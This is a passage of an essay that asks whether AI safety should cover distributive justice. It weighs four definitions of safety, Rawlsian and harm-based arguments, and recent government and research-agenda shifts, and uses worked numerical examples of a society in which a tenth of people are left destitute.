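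So the principle in a model's answer to one question is a poor guide to its choice on another. Verdicts also changed with the form of the question. People accepted 73% of shares when asked whether they were acceptable but kept only 31% when offered a swap, whereas DeepSeek-R1 accepted 25% and kept 46%. Changing the participants to pirates, siblings or refugees, or encouraging generosity in the prompt, made little consistent difference. This gives some support to Neuman's idea that models might judge without regard to identity, but a model whose verdicts depend on the form of the question doesn't apply one consistent standard of justice.

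An older and much smaller study, *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025), fits this pattern. It had Google's Gemma-7B play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. With named male and female players, Gemma offered 46% to 48% on average, close to an equal split, and as the other player it accepted almost any positive offer. Accepting such low offers seems at odds with the strictness in the audit, but calling a share of treasure unacceptable didn't cost any money, as refusing an offer does in the ultimatum game.

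Han and colleagues trained two models on the human answers to try to make them respond more like people. Phi-4-14B improved on some questions, but it did so by giving the most common human answer more often, not by getting better at identifying which divisions people found fair. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on questions about swaps fell by more than 40%. The researchers blame the small amount of human data available. More data might help, but a model that gives one answer to each question still can't represent people who are evenly divided.

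## Whether AI safety should include distributive justice

People disagree about whether faults in distributive justice count as safety faults. Examples include a score that ranks younger liver patients too low and a language model that applies different standards of fairness depending on the question. The dispute is partly about the definition of "safety", but that definition affects which research gets funded, which experts governments consult and which problems can stop a company from releasing a system.

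### Four positions

There are four main positions:

- The catastrophe view: AI safety means preventing disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control.
- The harm view: AI safety means preventing harm of any kind from AI, including the harm of an unjust distribution.
- The separate-requirement view: AI systems should be just as well as safe, but a system can pass one test and fail the other.
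- The floor view: AI safety includes a limited condition on distribution, for instance that no group ends up destitute or that no small group gains extreme power.

Policymakers have already written different views into their texts. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill. The Blueprint's principle of "safe and effective systems" covers harms such as discrimination. The bill, which the governor later vetoed, was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial damage. As Wang points out, a model could meet either standard and fail the other. (The phrase "distributional AGI safety" belongs to a different subject, the safety of large numbers of interacting AI agents.)

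AI systems distribute risks as well as benefits. Suppose a medical system injures 100 of the million people who use it, an average risk of 1 in 10,000. If 900,000 of them face a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the other 100,000 face a risk of 91 in 100,000, the average is the same, but the smaller group suffers 91 of the 100 injuries. Safety engineers already consider how risk is distributed to some extent. Toy standards, for example, treat children separately from the general public.

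The distribution of AI's benefits is harder to treat as a safety matter, because someone who gets none may be no worse off than before. Somebody must also bear the burden of safety measures. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, warn that safety requirements could hold back countries that want to use AI to reduce poverty.

### A tenth of people destitute

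Imagine an AI system that runs the economy of a society of 100 people. It works exactly as its owners intended, and it ends with 90 people at a welfare of 100 and ten people destitute, at 5. There are two ways this could have come about:

| What happens to the ten | Before | After | Total before | Total after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They become destitute | 100 people at 50 | 90 at 100, 10 at 5 | 5,000 | 9,050 |
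| They stay destitute | 90 people at 50, 10 at 5 | 90 at 100, 10 at 5 | 4,550 | 9,050 |

On the harm view, the system is clearly unsafe if the ten become destitute, because each of them loses 45 units. If they were already destitute, nobody loses anything. The harm view can then count them as harmed only if we say that the system gives them less than they are owed, which requires a theory of distributive justice.

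On the separate-requirement view, the system may be safe in both cases and is probably unjust in both. Its release then depends on whether injustice alone is enough to block it. On the floor view, the result depends on how the floor is worded. If nobody may be below 20, the system fails in both cases, but if the rule is only against pushing anyone below 20, it fails only in the case where the ten become destitute.

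Destitution among a tenth of the world's population, more than 800 million people, can count as a catastrophe, even though the system seems safe under the catastrophe view. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, cites a definition with a threshold of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Destitution among that many people would pass both. Anyone who wants to exclude it has to count only certain causes, such as weapons or loss of control, so their definition no longer depends only on how bad the outcome is.

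Some definitions also depend on what the designers intended. *Astra* (2026), a framework for assessing AI risks, defines safety risks as hazards from design flaws that make a system depart from its intended function. It includes socio-economic exclusion caused by skewed training data, but not intentional harms. Under this definition, the system in the example would be unsafe if it left out the ten people because of bad data, but not if its owners chose to leave them out, even though the ten would be equally poor in both cases.

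An AI system devoted to human welfare could still be bad for many people, as Growiec and Prettner concluded about the AI rulers they considered. If "aligned" means only that a system maximises someone's reasonable formula for welfare, then alignment doesn't protect those people.

### The argument from harm

The fullest defence of a broad definition comes from the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?* They ask which definition it would be best to have, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

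1. The boundaries of a research field affect what its members read, who gets funding and whom policymakers consult.
2. A good definition of AI safety should therefore explain what typical research in the field has in common and also help to reduce harm from AI.
3. Defining the field as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI does both better than any narrower or broader definition.
4. Social harms, including economic ones, are harms.
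5. Research on preventing social harms is therefore AI safety research.

Most of the argument is a defense of the third premise. Much technical safety research, such as studying how models work internally, uses existing systems and has no special connection to catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and instructions for bombs because of the text they learned from. Some feared catastrophes are also larger versions of harms that social scientists already study, such as damage to democracy. A still broader definition would include research with nothing in common.

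A natural worry is that a field this broad would give too little attention to work on catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevents the most harm.

This reply assumes that the broad field chooses projects only by how much harm they prevent. Real funders also respond to fashion, politics and what is easy to measure, and a broader field gives those pressures more scope. A narrow field does little damage if other fields study everything it leaves out, and researchers can study unfair lending without calling it safety. The comparison would need evidence about how research communities behave, but the paper mostly compares hypothetical communities.

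Choosing projects by the total harm they prevent is also an aggregate objective. Suppose one project would spare a million people one unit of harm each, and another would spare 1,000 people 900 units each. The first prevents 1,000,000 units and the second 900,000, so researchers using this objective would choose the first, although the second would save people from ruin. Researchers can therefore study economic harms and still ignore how harm is distributed when they set priorities.

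The argument also supports including only some work on distributive justice in AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude much work on power and legitimacy because it is not mainly about harm. They also exclude work seeking justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Their definition covers a system that makes people destitute, but it doesn't settle whether a system is unsafe when it makes most people rich and leaves others as poor as they were.

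### The argument from justice

*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) starts from Rawls's idea that principles of distributive justice apply to the "basic structure" of society, meaning the major institutions, such as the legal system and the economy, that assign rights and divide the advantages of cooperation. Gabriel argues that these institutions consist of people and technology working together, and that AI now shapes many of them. For example, algorithms help decide who gets bail, a loan, public housing or welfare payments. Gabriel concludes that the principles that apply to the institutions should also apply to the AI systems in them.

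Rawls gave two reasons for regulating an institution by principles of justice, and Gabriel thinks both apply to many AI systems. The first is that ordinary choices and transactions, left unregulated, can add up to inequalities so large that poor people have to accept whatever terms the rich offer. AI systems can speed this up. For example, when a lender's software labels someone a risk, the lender charges that person more, which makes them more likely to default. The second is that the institution deeply affects people's chances in life.

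It follows that developers and institutions must be able to justify these systems publicly, and that the systems must respect basic liberties and support fair equality of opportunity. The systems must also satisfy Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. A system that makes the worst off poorer violates this principle regardless of its other benefits, and even one that helps them may violate it if another design would have helped them more.

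The designers of the economy in the example could have built either of two other systems. Rawls's principle is about goods such as income and the social basis of self-respect, so for now the numbers serve as a rough measure of those goods.

| Design | 90 people | 10 people | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal | 100 | 5 | 9,050 |
| Protected | 95 | 40 | 8,950 |
| Equal | 80 | 80 | 8,000 |

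Under the difference principle, a designer would choose the equal design, whose total is nearly 12% below the highest. A designer who maximises either the total subject to a floor of 40 or the sum of square roots would choose the protected design, whose total is about 1% below the highest. The floor view and Gabriel's view both rule out the unequal design, but they can require different amounts of equality.

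Rawls's principle is difficult for a developer to apply because it is about the basic structure as a whole, and a developer usually controls only one part of it. Suppose one hiring system leaves a rich group with 100 and a poor group with 10, and taxes then move 25 from rich to poor, for a result of 75 and 35. A more equal hiring system leaves them with 50 and 25, and taxes move 5, for a result of 45 and 30. A developer who applied the principle to the hiring system alone would choose the second, even though the poor group has more after taxes under the first.

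Gabriel thinks that taxing and redistributing afterwards is necessary but not enough. Designers can prevent some inequalities that nobody can repair later, especially those that affect self-respect. For example, money may not make up for being treated as a suspect for years because of a welfare system's fraud detector. This is a good reason to consider how AI systems are designed as well as how people are taxed, but it doesn't show that every system has to satisfy the difference principle by itself.

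Gabriel's conclusion is about what AI should be aligned with and doesn't depend on calling injustice a safety problem. His argument therefore supports the separate-requirement view at least as well as the harm view. He thinks systems outside major institutions must also be compatible with justice, but finds the case for applying its full principles to them inconclusive.

### People the objective leaves out

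Another argument for inclusion comes from technical AI safety. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe a proof by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about systems that optimise only some of the features of the world a person cares about. Under certain assumptions, strong optimisation eventually makes things arbitrarily bad by that person's own standards, because the system takes resources from the features it ignores to improve the ones it measures.

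At a Stanford workshop in 2023, Hadfield-Menell suggested reading the features as belonging to different people. If Ann, Bob and Carl share 30 units of a resource and the system counts only Ann and Bob, it will give them 15 units each and Carl nothing. Carl loses the 10 units he would have had under an equal division, as well as missing out on the benefits of optimisation.

The proof assumes that the features are independent, and some participants at the workshop doubted that real systems closely match this assumption. For example, if Carl breathes the same air as Ann and Bob, a system that cleans it for them also helps him. The assumption is more plausible where people compete for jobs, housing or medicine.

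The argument shows why a system should count everybody, but not that it should distribute welfare fairly. A planner that maximises total welfare counts everybody equally and still leaves some people with nothing when it chooses outcome R.

Even so, the proof makes it harder to keep conflicts between people out of alignment research. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, argues that the alignment problem is often a conflict of interest between people, since almost any system creates winners and losers. An advertising company's system may do exactly what the company wants and make its users miserable. Calling the system misaligned then requires saying whose objectives should have counted.

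### Concept creep

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) compares current uses of "safety" with its traditional meaning in engineering. Engineers usually call a system safe if it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The acceptable level of risk varies between industries, and setting it always involves a value judgement.

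Psychologists call the gradual broadening of words for harm "concept creep". "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated aggression between children and now covers exclusion at work. Fearnley and Habli think that AI safety has broadened in two ways, to include new kinds of problem, such as systemic injustice, and milder ones, such as effects on mood. They attribute this partly to the technology, which affects people in ways that a closed system like a nuclear plant doesn't.

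They don't claim that the spread is a mistake, and they count human extinction as one of the new kinds of problem. Someone who holds the catastrophe view therefore can't exclude injustice just because traditional safety engineers didn't study it, since the same argument would exclude much of the research on loss of control.

The stronger objection is that a word that covers too much becomes useless for making decisions. If "safe" combines reliability, fairness and employment, a developer can't easily show that improving one has made another worse. Developers may also present general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. But a broader concept has an advantage when engineers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If safety could mean several things, they have to say which harms they considered, for whom, and why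 the remaining risk is acceptable. In the example economy, someone would have to defend the risk of destitution in writing.

There is also a practical worry that including distributive justice would make AI safety less focused. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, argues by analogy that the US agency that protects workers from physical harm would do its job less well if it also had to prevent discrimination and retrain people who lose their jobs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about extinction from AI, says that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects and should have different names.

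The comparison with workplace safety supports the separate-requirement view, but only because another US agency enforces the law against discrimination at work. If safety teams ignore distribution and nobody else can block a system for being unjust, then nobody enforces the separate requirement. Whether someone has that power matters more than whether distributive justice is called part of safety. A company could satisfy Yudkowsky by having one team for catastrophe and another for justice, each able to stop a release. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would prefer one team, because they think separate "ethics" and "safety" teams miss what their problems have in common.

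Albergotti also reports a fear that including bias and diversity would make all of AI safety look partisan, and so endanger work on bioweapons. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House Blueprint, replied that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. Fearnley and Habli start from traditional engineering, so for them concern about injustice expands the scope of safety, whereas Nelson starts from a decade of work on harmful algorithms, so for her leaving it out narrows that scope.

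### When a safe system is still unjust

Some people who care about justice want to keep it separate from safety. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, fears that politicians will use the word "safety" to reduce questions about power to paperwork. Activists who object to constant surveillance of workers might then be able to ask only for audits and risk reports, and the surveillance could pass those audits.

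Chen takes this precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. In the 1940s the Truman administration promoted a right to safety from "lawless violence", partly to protect Black Americans from white mobs. According to Murakawa, this made state violence look legitimate as long as it followed procedure. Reformers came to demand better-run police forces and prisons, and the prison system grew.

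Kasy's analysis of fairness tests shows how something similar could happen with AI, though the analogy is loose, since an audit of a hiring algorithm is very different from a prison and audits do find faults. A hiring system passes one common test if the people it selects are equally productive, on average, in each demographic group. An employer that can perfectly predict which workers will be profitable, and hires exactly those, always passes, however unequal the result. In the example, a system that hires the 90 profitable people and leaves ten with no income could be certified as fair.

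Kasy therefore recommends evaluating how a system changes people's welfare, then weighing gains against losses with an explicit social welfare function. The evaluation would reveal the ten people's poverty, but the decision would still depend on which function was chosen. A regulator who used total welfare would still approve the system.

The worry about safe labels gives reason to doubt the harm view when developers write the tests, and it also applies to the floor view. If safety requires only that nobody becomes destitute, a company may treat any outcome above that level as acceptable. A floor works better as a condition for releasing a system than as a definition of justice.

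### What official definitions cover

In 2023, governments often defined AI safety broadly. A British discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms to consider. Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk". President Biden's executive order on AI covered civil rights and lost jobs as well as biological weapons.

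Official bodies have since moved towards narrower definitions of AI safety. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A year earlier, as Fearnley and Habli note, the institute had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among properties relevant to safety.

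The United States made similar changes. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons among its priorities. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the administration told the government's standards agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. The plan also covered workers' jobs and training, but under a separate heading.

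These changes partly support the fear that AI safety would lose its political support if it were defined broadly. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes but continued to work on weapons and cyberattacks, so the concerns that lost official backing were mostly the social ones.

The main scientific assessment has also narrowed its scope. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. Unlike the first edition, it doesn't cover bias, privacy, copyright or the environment, partly because a United Nations panel deals with some of these issues.

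The report by Bengio and colleagues covers inequality in its discussion of risks to the labour market. Around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones involve tasks that AI could affect. Income may move from workers to the owners of companies that develop or use AI. The report cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to economic growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. It treats widening inequality as a possible effect of AI, but doesn't say how much would be too much or recommend policies.

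Technical research agendas leave out distribution almost entirely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists priorities ranging from cyberattacks and child safety to mental health and loss of control. None is about who gains or loses income. It excludes policy research and emphasises problems that rival companies and countries can work on together without giving up much. A pandemic would harm all of them, but they disagree about who should receive AI's profits.

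The AI companies' own safety frameworks are similarly narrow. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which examines how AI research treats race, adopts the definition of safety that dominates those frameworks and classifies the unjust distribution of burdens as AI ethics. The paper acknowledges that research on race falls mostly outside safety partly because of this definition.

The European Union's AI Act is closest to the separate-requirement view. Its statement of purpose lists health, safety and fundamental rights as separate things to protect. It sets stricter rules for systems used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who can receive public benefits. It also bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. But these protections are much narrower than distributive justice. A system could leave a tenth of people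 destitute without discriminating against a protected group or exploiting anyone's vulnerability.

### Sharing the benefits

If safety rules don't cover the distribution of benefits, other arrangements have to. Under one proposal, the windfall clause, AI companies would promise now to give away a large part of any extraordinary future profits. OpenAI promises more vaguely in its charter to use its influence over very advanced AI for the benefit of all. Governments could also tax the gains and pay everyone an income.

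Other proposals try to change who gains in the first place. Bengio and colleagues mention slowing AI's introduction to give workers time to adapt, and developing systems that create new tasks for people instead of only replacing them. In a foreword to the same report, India's technology minister connects AI safety in poorer countries with fair access to data and computing power. Retraining is another common suggestion, but studies of it have had mixed results.

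In the example, moving from the unequal design to the protected one means that each of the 90 people loses 5 units and each of the other ten gains 35. A government could try to achieve much the same by taxing the 90 to pay the ten after the system is running. This is harder if the 90 live in one country and the ten in another, because they share no tax system.

A promise to share later also depends on who has power later. If the owners of the system no longer need other people's work and can ignore their votes, nobody can make the owners keep that promise. This is why Kasy wants democratic public control over what AI systems maximise, and over the data and computers they need. It is also a reason to add a limit on concentrated power to the floor view's minimum level of welfare, since the people at the bottom may not be able to defend that minimum by themselves.
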